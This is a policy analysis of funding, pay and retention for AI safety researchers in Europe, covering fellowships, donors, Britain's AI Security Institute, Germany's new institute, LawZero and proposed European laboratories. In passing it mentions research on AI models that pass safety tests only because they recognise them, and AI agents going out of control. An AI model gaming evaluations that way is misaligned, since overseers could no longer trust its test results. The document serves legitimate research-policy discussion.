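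A later MATS survey, from 2025, received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go*, which analyses the survey, warns that alumni chose whether to take part and that successful ones were far more likely to do so. Most responses also came from recent cohorts, who had had little time to leave. ERA, another fellowship, presents selected alumni and doesn't give a rate. One alumna in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* took a research post at the Centre for the Governance of AI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft, so she has stayed in the subject but left public-interest research.

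Nobody seems to have published the share of fellows who are still in the field one, two or three years later. The analysis of 600 profiles lists this as an open question and describes the steps to answer it as quite straightforward. The work would be inexpensive to fund, and funders would learn more from it than from another survey of volunteers. It should also record where fellows live, because Europe loses a researcher when a European trains in Berkeley and stays there, even though that is a success for MATS.

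### The GTR fund

In September 2026 Jan Beckers, a German investor who made his money in technology, offered longer support. He is committing €50 million over three to seven years to reduce risks from advanced AI. The Global Technology Risk Foundation (GTR), which he and his sister Lisa founded in Berlin in 2023, has opened the GTR AI Safety Fund for individuals and non-profit organisations. The foundation says that support can range from first money for research or computing to several years of help with building an organisation. The foundation's earlier recipients include Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Safe AI Germany.

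If all €50 million went on researchers, at the cost assumed for ELSA, it would pay for about 178 people for three years or 76 for seven. In practice it will pay for fewer, because some will go on computing and running organisations. It is also unclear whether the €50 million includes investments in companies, which Beckers makes separately through his family office.

Since 14 September, people have been able to apply to the fund or be nominated at any time. Somebody whose job ended with ELSA's grant on 31 August could apply two weeks later, without waiting for a call in her subject. Nominations can reach people who would not have thought of applying, but they also favour people the nominators already know. Unlike Howard Hughes, GTR also considers researchers nobody has nominated.

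The fund is looking for "particularly ambitious, entrepreneurial individuals". That description fits a researcher who wants to start an institute for testing AI models better than one who wants to spend seven years improving a verification tool at TU Wien, though the second may be just as useful. GTR tailors its support to each recipient, so it could fund the second researcher anyway.

| | WASP recruitment package | Pivotal fellowship | GTR AI Safety Fund |
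|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 12 to 16 years of researchers' work | £6,000 to £8,000 plus expenses | €50 million in total |
| Length | four years | nine weeks, then up to six months | varies; several years possible |
| Employer | university | none; fellows receive a stipend | depends on the recipient |
| Renewal | none announced; recruits can seek other grants | application for an extension | no published rule |
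| When the money ends | university has to pay | fellow looks for a post | recipient needs another funder |
| Who stayed | no figures for recruits; 72% of WASP's doctorates live in Sweden | no figures for later years | too early to tell |

### Relying on a few donors

The largest donor in AI safety is probably Coefficient Giving, an American organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* reports more than 570 grants for technical research, policy work and training. There seems to be no total for Europe, so it is unclear how many European researchers depend on this funding.

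The Talos Network, a European organisation, trains people for careers in AI policy rather than technical research, and places some of them in think tanks and public bodies for six months. Between 2022 and 2025, 58 of its 83 alumni moved into relevant roles. Most of its budget has come from Coefficient Giving. Talos found that some government institutions are reluctant or unable to accept staff funded by a single American donor, so it set out to raise €200,000 from other donors, enough for ten placements. It admits that the source of funding doesn't always determine whether an institution accepts someone.

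A public laboratory might face similar doubts if it tested AI models for a regulator while an American donor paid its staff. Even if the donor never interfered, a company that disliked the results could easily object to the funding.

Reliance on one donor also makes a career less secure. Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of leaving the field in any year. A researcher with grants from two unrelated donors would have a $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ chance of losing both in the same year. If both grants came from the same donor, the chance would be 10%. In AI safety this risk is often hidden, because the same donor may pay for a fellowship, its extension and the charity that later hires the fellow. Even two separate donors may run short of money at the same time if their wealth comes from technology shares.

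AI safety lost a major donor in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund had become a major supporter of the field within months. Its staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised.

WASP also depends on a single donor, the Wallenberg foundation, for 86% of its money. The risk there is smaller because universities employ the researchers and the foundation commits funds years ahead. If the foundation stopped extending WASP now, universities would have until 2034 to adjust. AI safety donors could also commit funds earlier without spending more, by promising money they already expect to give. The Alignment Project instead spreads the risk by combining government money with contributions from companies.

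These donors also have advantages. They decide quickly, and they supported AI safety when hardly any public agency would. A charity with one committed donor may be better off than a university group that has to persuade a new panel every three years. A researcher would be sensible to take the money and look for a second source while the first lasts, but the search takes time she could spend on research.

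### Do ten-year commitments come too late?

Some people in AI safety think long commitments are a mistake, because AI systems may soon do most of the research themselves. Coefficient Giving has a category for new projects that would matter most if very powerful AI arrived soon. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A ten-year commitment made in October 2026 would be only 17 months old by then. A doctoral student who started that same October with four years of funding would finish two and a half years after OpenAI's target date.

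Anthropic's own measurements give this argument some support. The company reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had contributed. The figure covers all AI development at one company and doesn't show how well a model can do safety research.

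Other forecasts are much slower. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, in April and May 2026. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, if it arrives this century at all. If they are right, a ten-year commitment made today will end long before that. But the institute's definition requires the AI to outdo nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could automate much of AI research well before it could replace a good lawyer. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

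A donor can't wait for this dispute to end, but it can work out what its choice depends on. Suppose it has enough money for 30 years of researchers' work and can employ either ten people for three years or three people for ten. Let $p$ be the chance that AI takes over most research after year three. If that happens, each later year of a person's work is worth only a share $h$ of what it was. If it doesn't, the three long-serving people are worth more per year by a proportion $b$, because they build up experience and spend less time on applications. The short plan is worth 30 in both cases. The long plan is better if

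$$(1-p)\,30\,(1+b) + p\,(9 + 21h) > 30$$

With $b = 0.3$, an invented figure, the answer depends mostly on $h$.

| Value of a person's work after AI takes over | Long plan is better if the chance of takeover is below |
|---|---|
| none ($h = 0$) | 30% |
| half ($h = 0.5$) | 46% |
| four-fifths ($h = 0.8$) | 68% |

So a donor who takes OpenAI's target seriously might still choose the long plan, provided people remain useful afterwards. The usual reason to expect this is that somebody will have to check the results. OpenAI describes its current system as a research intern that works under human direction, while people set the priorities. A computer can check every step of a proof that a braking controller is safe, but an engineer has to notice if the specification leaves out pedestrians, which would make the proof worthless. Independent checks would matter even more if a company's models produced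 the evidence that its next model is safe.

This reply has limits, because AI systems may become better than people at checking too, and a few specialists could never read everything that thousands of automated researchers produced. They would have to examine samples and decide which automated checks to trust. That work is different from writing papers and would perhaps need fewer people. But it takes experience that nobody can acquire in the few months after a company announces a breakthrough.

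As with project grants, fixing a research plan for ten years is harder to justify than employing people for that long. WASP began as a programme on autonomous systems. It added software in 2016, AI in 2018 and later cybersecurity, and in 2026 it announced a project on large language models. It had recruited many of its researchers before the release of ChatGPT made such people scarce.

If a donor expects automation by 2028, a new doctoral programme that produces its first graduates in 2030 is probably the worst use of its money. Keeping an experienced specialist whose contract is about to end would help immediately, whichever forecast is right.

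## Government institutes as employers and funders: Britain and Germany

A government can keep AI reliability researchers by hiring them itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has employed AI researchers since 2023 and gives grants to researchers elsewhere. Germany decided in June 2026 to build an institute on the British model, but has not settled how much the institute may pay its staff.

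### What the British institute pays

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models, often before their release, and studies how to make them safer. Its technical posts fall outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital, data and technology specialists. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a call for researchers who work on controlling AI agents, splits each salary into a base and a technical allowance.

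| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

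The base salary appears to follow ordinary civil service pay, so the allowance is roughly what the government adds for AI expertise. At the top level, the allowance nearly doubles the base salary. The pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary, not including the allowance. If it were calculated on the full £145,000, it would be about £42,000 a year.

Advertised pay has not risen recently. A 2025 advertisement, IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offered the same totals at the two highest levels, with a base of £68,770. AISI has since raised the base by 8.5% and reduced the allowance by an equal sum. New recruits get a slightly better pension, but inflation has cut the value of their pay.

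Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) still pays well for public research. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered a security researcher £45,505 to £51,465 on a two-year contract. Pay at AISI's lowest technical level starts 26% above the top of that range. A new group leader at CISPA, Germany's Helmholtz centre for information security, starts on about €82,000, or £71,000 at €1.15 to the pound, which is within the pay range for AISI's lowest level. Frontier labs probably pay more than all three.

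AISI could afford to pay more. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, its annual budget is about £66 million. If it had 100 employees, all on the top salary, their pay and pensions would cost

$$100 \times (145{,}000 + 21{,}600) \approx 16.7 \text{ million}$$

pounds, a quarter of the budget. The limit on salaries is therefore probably political. A minister has to justify paying a 30-year-old researcher more than the senior officials she reports to.

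### Who joins and who leaves

An undated AISI advertisement, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, asked applicants to be able to stay for at least 24 months. This is a minimum commitment from the employee, and the job does not necessarily end after two years. It is unclear how many of the technical staff have permanent contracts. Some are on secondment, so they presumably have another employer to return to.

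The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *The Alignment Project* that it has recruited more than 100 technical staff. A May 2026 New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, put its total staff at roughly 100. Both figures could be right if some of the recruits have left, but they are too imprecise to give a turnover rate, and AISI doesn't seem to publish one.

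A few departures from AISI are public. Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to join AISI and became its chief scientist, announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He plans to start a non-profit organisation for alignment research there and to continue advising AISI. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, lists Yarin Gal as a former research director. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that Wallich, who helped develop AISI's training for civil servants, now runs a fellowship at the Constellation Institute. Three people are too few to show a pattern, and AISI staff who move to frontier labs may be less likely to announce it.

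Irving's account is more useful on why a specialist might choose a public employer. While at DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do fitted better inside a company. He now calls this "a bad take". He writes that work needing full-scale training or complete access to a new model's internals is still easiest at a company, but that company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies. He was encouraging people to apply to AISI when he wrote this, so he had a reason to favour it, but he is also one of the few people who have worked at a senior level in both places.

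AISI researchers can also study several frontier models before their release, which most universities cannot offer. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside America that could test it, and it published results six days after the announcement. For a specialist in testing language models, this access removes one of the main reasons to join a frontier lab.

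AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle for newcomers. The two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every post needs clearance, so a specialist from Vienna could join AISI, but she might have to wait years before working on its most sensitive projects.

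A researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute would also depend on what ministers want from it. They renamed it in 2025 to emphasise security, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* says his appointment appears to confirm the focus on national security. The government's website now places the institute in the Cabinet Office, while the institute's own careers page still places it in the science ministry. These changes may benefit a specialist in cyberattacks, but someone who verifies medical devices would probably find little to do there.

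### The Alignment Project

AISI reaches more researchers through its grants. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. In February 2026, it announced another £12 million and the first 60 winners in AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average is

$$\frac{27{,}000{,}000}{60} = 450{,}000$$

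pounds per project, although individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. At the cost assumed for ELSA, £450,000 pays for about five and a half years of one researcher's work, for instance two people for almost three years. The Tübingen grant, which pays five researchers for two years, must be well above the average.

More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the success rate was at most 7.5%, similar to a Marie Curie fellowship's. But the first application was only an expression of interest. Only shortlisted applicants wrote a full proposal, and about 59% of them were funded. This wastes much less of researchers' time than asking everyone for a full proposal.

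According to the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, winners can receive cash for salaries and other research costs, and cloud computing credits for training models and running experiments. Each shortlisted team worked for four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert who helped it improve its proposal. A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment. The institute's alignment researchers can continue to advise teams during the project. It is unclear whether the £27 million includes the computing credits. If it does, there is less money for salaries than the average suggests.

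AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its progress, though it may pay in advance in exceptional cases. A university can easily pay a postdoc for a month before the money arrives, but a new non-profit with two employees may not be able to, and a late report could delay somebody's salary.

Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to decide by 19 November, in less than half the time the European Commission allows itself. It announced the winners in February, so it may have missed that deadline.

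The project's main weakness for careers is that researchers can't count on another round. In February, AISI promised to open one in the summer. It later said on its website that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. A postdoc who had planned her next two years around the summer round would have had to change her plans.

The money also isn't reserved for Europe. The winners come from eight countries, and the three projects AISI described in its announcement are at LawZero in Montreal, at Yale and MIT, and at Stanford.

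### What company money means for independence

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support the project, but it is unclear how much each gave. AISI is taking money from OpenAI and Anthropic while also testing their models.

Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, a news summary, reports that OpenAI has promised its contribution will not influence which projects AISI chooses. Mia Glaese, a vice-president at OpenAI, said in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". But the rules for the first round, which opened with Anthropic and Amazon among the funders, let each funder review and score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms for the grants it paid for.

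A company could use such a rule to favour research it finds useful, even with no wish to suppress criticism. A proposal to show that a popular safety method doesn't work might then get less support. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The risk is also smaller than it would be if companies paid AISI's testers, because most alignment research aims to make models safer, and its results only help if companies adopt them. This reasoning applies less well to the Tübingen project, whose findings could show that a company's model passed its safety tests only because it recognised them.

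AISI could deal with most of this by excluding companies from the scoring and publishing which funder paid for each project. It should do the same for its advisers. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded LawZero, sits on the project's expert advisory board, and LawZero won a grant. Outsiders can't tell whether the board had any part in individual decisions.

AISI's reliance on companies for access to models probably threatens its independence more than OpenAI's funding does. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about 8% of AISI's budget for one year, and the government could replace that money. Early access to a model would be much harder to replace if a company withdrew it after an unwelcome report.

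### Two university labs and a gift of computing

In March 2026 the British government invited bids for a Fundamental AI Research Lab, offering up to £40 million over six years. Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of Google DeepMind, chaired the review panel, according to Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research*. In June, UKRI chose two winners instead of one and raised the total to as much as £60 million. University College London leads SOFAIR, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh. Oxford leads BOLD, with University College London and Imperial College London.

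Six years is long for a British grant, but the universities cannot yet rely on the full amount. Each lab gets about £8 million at first, and UKRI will release the rest only after an assessment in autumn 2026. Ntumba reports in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* that BOLD's share is up to £30 million, so nearly three-quarters of its money depends on a review a few months after the announcement. A cautious university would wait for the result before offering anyone a six-year contract. The safest posts may be those for doctoral students, since each lab has £2 million set aside for at least ten of them.

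None of the £60 million is reserved for reliability. The government's press release, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, mainly emphasises lower costs and open-source technology, with dependable AI as one aim among several. SOFAIR will look for new AI model designs, and its director, David Barber, mentions inaccurate answers as a fault he wants to fix. BOLD works on learning algorithms, robots and AI that cooperates with people. Some of this work could make systems more reliable, but a lab could meet its own goals without employing any specialists in verification or security.

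On 14 October 2026, Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years, according to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*. Most will go to the wider British research community and the rest to BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial. Nvidia says that all of it is for research on the safety and security of AI agents, but the part for the university labs also covers basic work on agents, so the gift is not strictly limited to AI reliability.

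At $1.33 to the pound, the pledge is worth about £188 million, seven times the size of the Alignment Project. Nvidia set that value itself, and providing the computing may cost it less. The gift also doesn't cover salaries, so a group in York that won $500,000 worth of computing a year would still need another grant to employ the postdoc who uses it. For groups that already have secure staff, five years of computing could be very useful, provided they don't have to reapply for it every few months.

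Nvidia also has interests here. It sells chips to the companies whose models the researchers will study, and the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab Festival launches* listed it among BOLD's collaborators before the pledge.

### Germany's institute and the pay rules

Germany's National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute for AI safety and security. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, promised that the institute would have world-class experts who would quickly test new models and advise the government, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. He cited AISI as an example to follow.

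Experts of that rank are hard to hire on German public pay scales. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reported that Bitkom, the digital industry association, asked for salaries outside those scales so that the institute could test models on equal terms with companies such as OpenAI. Bitkom's position paper (2026) proposed a limited company owned by the federal government and a law exempting it from the Besserstellungsverbot, the rule against paying staff more than comparable federal employees. Kira (2025), a think tank on AI risks, had already recommended both, following the example of SPRIND, the federal agency for breakthrough innovation.

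The institute would probably need both changes. A company can sign its own employment contracts and make decisions without going through a ministry, but if it depends on federal grants, the rule still limits what it can pay. CISPA is also a government-owned company, and its founding director's salary shows that Germany can pay one person a great deal. The recent amendment extending the exemption to non-profit research institutes might also cover the new institute, but it is unclear whether a body that mainly advises the government would count as one.

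*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a "virtual" institution built from two existing agencies. A ministry spokesperson said it was operating by early August, and it officially launched on 31 August as AISI Deutschland. The government plans to expand its staff and range of subjects in a second phase, but its legal form is still undecided, and there seems to be no published budget or staff target. Until it has its own legal form, its experts are presumably employed by the two agencies on ordinary federal pay.

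dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* explains how the agencies divide the work. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) deals with attacks and misuse, while the Federal Network Agency deals with unintended faults, such as a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late. This repeats the separation between security and safety that already divides researchers. A sticker that makes a braking system overlook the car ahead would concern both agencies, so one of them would have to know when to call the other.

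The arrangement also complicates the institute's relations with AI companies. The institute is supposed to have no regulatory powers, so that companies will share their models with it. But the Federal Network Agency is due to become Germany's central authority for enforcing the EU's AI Act, and a company might hesitate to show an unreleased model to colleagues of the people who could fine it. The German government at first had no access to Mythos. Without access to such models, the institute would lack one of AISI's main attractions for researchers, even if it paid them well.

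The permanent location of Germany's AI Security Institute matters to the institutions around it. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken are competing to host it, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. In Saarbrücken, it would be close to CISPA's specialists and have a strong incentive to recruit them.

### LawZero in Berlin

Germany is also paying for AI safety research at a foreign organisation. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to answer from evidence without pursuing goals of its own, and to act as a check on other developers' AI agents. According to LawZero (2026), the money will help pay for more researchers, a computing centre in Canada and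 an office in Berlin.

Neither LawZero's announcement nor the report by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit breaks down the total, and Germany's share doesn't seem to be public. At 1.6 Canadian dollars to the euro, the total is about €188 million. To illustrate, if the two countries split it equally, Germany would pay €94 million, more than one and a half times CISPA's core funding for 2025. It is also unclear how long the funding will last and how large the Berlin office will be.

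What Europe gains will depend on these details. An office with 50 researchers on long contracts would be one of the larger AI safety employers on the continent. If the office had only five, Germany would mostly have paid for research and computing in Canada. Germany could still benefit if Scientist AI worked, since it would be useful everywhere, but that would do little to keep specialists in Europe.

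LawZero says its non-profit structure protects it from market and government pressure. With this much public money, its protection from government pressure will depend on the terms of the grant.

| | AISI technical post | Alignment Project | BOLD and SOFAIR | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £65,000 to £145,000 a year | £450,000 per project on average | up to £60 million | up to CAD 300 million |
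| Length | unclear; one advertisement asked for at least 24 months | varies; two years in Tübingen | six years | unclear |
| Employer | British government | winner's institution | universities | LawZero |
| Renewal | no published rule | none; similar round unlikely in 2026 | most of the money depends on an assessment in autumn 2026 | none announced |
| When the money ends | government has to renew the budget | institution or another funder has to pay | universities or another funder have to pay | LawZero needs another funder |
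| Who stayed | only a few departures known | too early to tell | too early to tell | too early to tell |

### New specialists or the same ones?

A new institute can fill its posts within months, but training a specialist takes years, so at first most of its hires must come from other organisations. If they come from universities, the country may have a stronger institute but fewer people to teach the next generation.

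Britain offers some evidence of this. AISI presents senior recruits from the University of Oxford as one of its strengths, and the New York Times lists academia among the main sources of its staff. Other public employers find it hard to compete with its pay. A researcher who moves there from the Alan Turing Institute stays in the subject, in public-interest research and in Britain, so she counts as retained under every definition, even though her old team has to replace her.

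The competition is about to increase. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised AISI an extra £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £70 million for a centre at the National Cyber Security Centre, £165 million for a biosecurity programme, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go out of control. Several of these bodies will want people who understand both AI and security. For posts that need the highest clearance, they can usually hire only people who have lived in Britain for ten years. The Alan Turing Institute's security post also required eligibility for that clearance. More money will not quickly increase the number of people who qualify, so public employers may mostly end up bidding against each other.

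But AISI has brought in people from outside European universities. Irving came from a company. Xander Davies, a young American who leads a team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Only a full count of the staff's previous employers could show how typical these two are.

AISI's grants also add researchers to universities. At the cost assumed earlier, £27 million could employ about 165 researchers for two years, more than AISI's technical staff. Even if half of that staff had come from universities, the grants would replace them several times over while the funding lasted. But many of the funded researchers work outside Britain, and their contracts end with the grants, while the people AISI recruited may never return to a university.

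The 740 or so unsuccessful applications to the Alignment Project suggest that money for posts is scarcer than people who want them. Some applicants were surely unsuitable, and others already had secure jobs. But AISI had shortlisted 41 of the proposals it rejected. Funding those too would have cost about £18 million at the average grant, or 15% of the extra money AISI received in October.

Training will matter more in the long run. BOLD and SOFAIR will fund at least 20 doctoral students, though not necessarily in reliability. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes a new centre in Manchester meant to develop talent. AISI's courses have reached more than 400 civil servants, but they teach the basics of frontier AI, and few attendees will become researchers.

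Germany can still avoid taking specialists away from teaching, because its institute has barely begun to hire. The institute could employ a professor for two days a week and leave her at her university for the other three, much as CISPA shares some of its researchers with universities. She could introduce her students to the newest models if companies agreed, and the university would not have to replace her. Joint posts are awkward for work with classified information, and each employer can easily expect a full week's work. Such posts would also be hard to arrange if the institute were in Berlin and the specialist taught in Munich.

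## Plans for a central European laboratory: CERN for AI, RAISE and EFAI

Britain's and Germany's institutes each serve one government, so they do little about the borders between Europe's research systems. Three plans would pool resources across countries. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wants the EU and its partners to build a very large laboratory called "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics centre near Geneva. The European Commission has instead started RAISE, which coordinates existing institutes. On 2 December 2026, seven governments launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which plans a smaller laboratory with its own researchers.

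### One laboratory, two ways of working

*CERN for AI* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), CFG's first detailed proposal, suggested bringing the researchers together in a single "talent hub" and putting the computers in one to five other places. It estimated the cost at €30 to €35 billion over three years, presumably mostly for computing. That averages about €10.8 billion a year, roughly seven times CERN's budget.

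Researchers would be a small item in such a budget. At the cost assumed for ELSA, 1% of one year's money would employ

$$\frac{0.01 \times 10{,}800{,}000{,}000}{1.25 \times 75{,}000} \approx 1{,}150$$

people, more than CISPA's entire staff. At three times the salary, it would still employ nearly 400.

*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes that the laboratory combine two ways of organising research. The first comes from the American defence research agency ARPA (now DARPA), which gives programme directors money to spend on outside groups. ARPA-style agencies avoid hiring researchers full-time so that directors can move money when a plan changes. The second is the focused research organisation, which hires a full-time team for one goal.

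Suppose the laboratory started a programme on proofs about neural networks. A director could pay a group at TU Wien to develop the method, and the university would remain the group's employer. An in-house team could then test the method on a powerful unreleased model, if needed, without sending the model to every partner. CFG also expects in-house researchers to exchange ideas faster.

For the group in Vienna, this money would be much like ARIA's, with the same risk that a director changes the plan. In-house staff might have more security, depending on their contracts. CFG considers competitive pay essential for attracting and keeping good people, but it recommends a legal form that could make high salaries difficult: a joint undertaking, a type of EU body that can combine public and private money. Existing joint undertakings generally employ their staff under EU rules, which set pay by grade,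 so the founding governments would probably have to agree on an exception. CFG recognises that hiring restrictions have troubled other European institutions.

Juijn and colleagues hoped to address emigration, among other problems. They reported that 71% of AI researchers who had attended graduate school in Europe still worked there, while more than 13% had left for the United States. These figures cover AI research in general.

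### How much would serve reliability?

CFG puts research on reliability and interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its answers) first among the laboratory's four areas of work. The other three areas are turning promising methods into large systems, building applications, and improving hardware. Juijn and colleagues wanted trustworthy AI to be the core mission, with several research approaches running in parallel. They argued that the EU should not rely on foreign companies, which have to make a profit, to solve the problem.

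The best argument for such a laboratory is probably that it could give university researchers access to a large model. If a public laboratory trained its own, it could let them retrain the model and examine its internal workings, which they cannot do with companies' private models.

But CFG also wants the laboratory to improve Europe's economy and security from the first day, and eventually to be able to advance the most powerful AI systems. If ministers grew impatient for products, managers could be tempted to move people from reliability to applications. CFG proposes an expert board to check that the work still fits the mission, but the member countries would keep final control, and their ministers might be the ones asking for products.

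People who worry about AI risk may also object to adding another developer of frontier models. *Frontier AI initiative*, a later article from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that a proposed non-profit laboratory would escape much of the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". That seems right about commercial pressure, but governments that fund a laboratory to catch up with America and China may well put pressure on it themselves.

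It is also doubtful that the laboratory could keep up. According to the same article, the cost of developing frontier models grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. At that rate it would grow by a factor of about 43 in three years ($3.5^3 \approx 43$), so a budget fixed at the start would soon be too small. The blueprint was more hopeful, arguing from the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company with comparatively little money, that the richest developer would not necessarily win.

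Reliability researchers may not need models as advanced as the leaders', because they can study many faults in a model that is a year or two behind. But for a problem like test awareness, an older model may not be capable enough to show the behaviour.

### RAISE

In 2024 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, much as CERN does. The phrase "CERN for AI" has since been used for several different things. When the European Commission (2025) announced its plan for AI gigafactories, von der Leyen described this partnership with industry as "akin to a CERN for AI". Gigafactories are large computing centres, so they provide researchers with computing power but not jobs.

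RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe) is closer to the original promise. The Commission started the pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe, and planned another €600 million to give researchers and start-ups more computing power. RAISE is a virtual institute, so its researchers remain with their own employers. One part supports the use of AI in other sciences, and the other supports research on AI itself, including safe and secure frontier models.

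At the cost per researcher assumed for ELSA, €107 million would pay for about 380 researchers for three years, roughly ten times as many as ELSA could afford. But some of the money is for networks and training. The researchers would also be spread over fields from materials to medicine, and it is unclear how many of the posts will go to AI reliability research. There also seems to be no published figure for how much of the computing money had reached researchers by late 2026.

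RAISE will not help anyone whose contract is about to end. If a call closes in September 2027 and the Commission takes the eight months it allows itself, partners will sign their grants in May 2028. If calls are left for the next research programme, which begins in 2028, projects could easily start as late as 2029. By then, a postdoc who lost her job when ELSA's grant ended would have been looking for work for more than two years.

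CFG sees RAISE as a useful way to coordinate and better fund Europe's existing expertise, but thinks security-sensitive research should happen inside one organisation. RAISE's advantage is that it can begin without new buildings, a founding treaty or a dispute over location. Its members also keep their teaching posts and contacts with local companies.

### EFAI and its billion euros

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched EFAI with the Commission. According to the Élysée's official statement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the initiative combines public computing capacity with private investment. The governments plan to form a consortium that will pool their computing time and own the laboratory, which will be a non-profit European company. The Lebanese news site Libnanews reports that the laboratory will hire the researchers, choose projects and divide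 the computing time among them.

The organisers value the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, but much of this is not cash. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and help from engineers. The partners include AMD, an American chipmaker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group Schwarz. The launch statement does not give each company's share or how much cash the laboratory will receive.

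That amount largely determines how many people the laboratory can employ. The following estimates assume that the laboratory spends all the private cash on researchers and their overheads, in equal amounts each year for five years.

| Cash share of the €800 million | Researchers at €75,000 a year | Researchers at €150,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 85 |
| 25% | 427 | 213 |
| 50% | 853 | 427 |

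Unless governments add cash of their own, the real number would be lower, because the laboratory also needs administrators and engineers. Even so, EFAI could become one of the larger public-interest employers of AI researchers in Europe. But if most of the €800 million turned out to be computing time, EFAI might employ fewer people than CISPA.

The governments are also considering providing 100 million hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) each year for five years. With 8,760 hours in a year, this is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. Companies were already building clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips in early 2025. The value of this computing time also depends on which machines the governments offer and whether researchers can use enough of them at once for a large experiment.

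It is unclear whether the €1 billion includes these hours. Subtracting the private €800 million leaves a little over €200 million. If that were the value of all 500 million hours, each would be worth about 40 cents, but commercial providers usually charge several times as much for an hour on a recent processor. Either the total includes only some of the public computing, or the hours were valued well below commercial prices.

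Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027. By then the organisers have to find a director, set up the consortium and the company, and reserve the computing time. They have not yet said how long researchers' contracts will be. As a company, the laboratory may be able to make better offers than a German university.

### Is reliability one of EFAI's aims?

An earlier plan for a European laboratory, the European Frontier AI Initiative, had the stated aim of making frontier models more reliable as well as more capable. France, Germany and the Commission announced it and planned to launch it in the first quarter of 2026, promising competitive salaries and scientific freedom. EFAI has the same initials, a similar legal form and some of the same founders, so it is probably the same project with a new name, more members and a later start.

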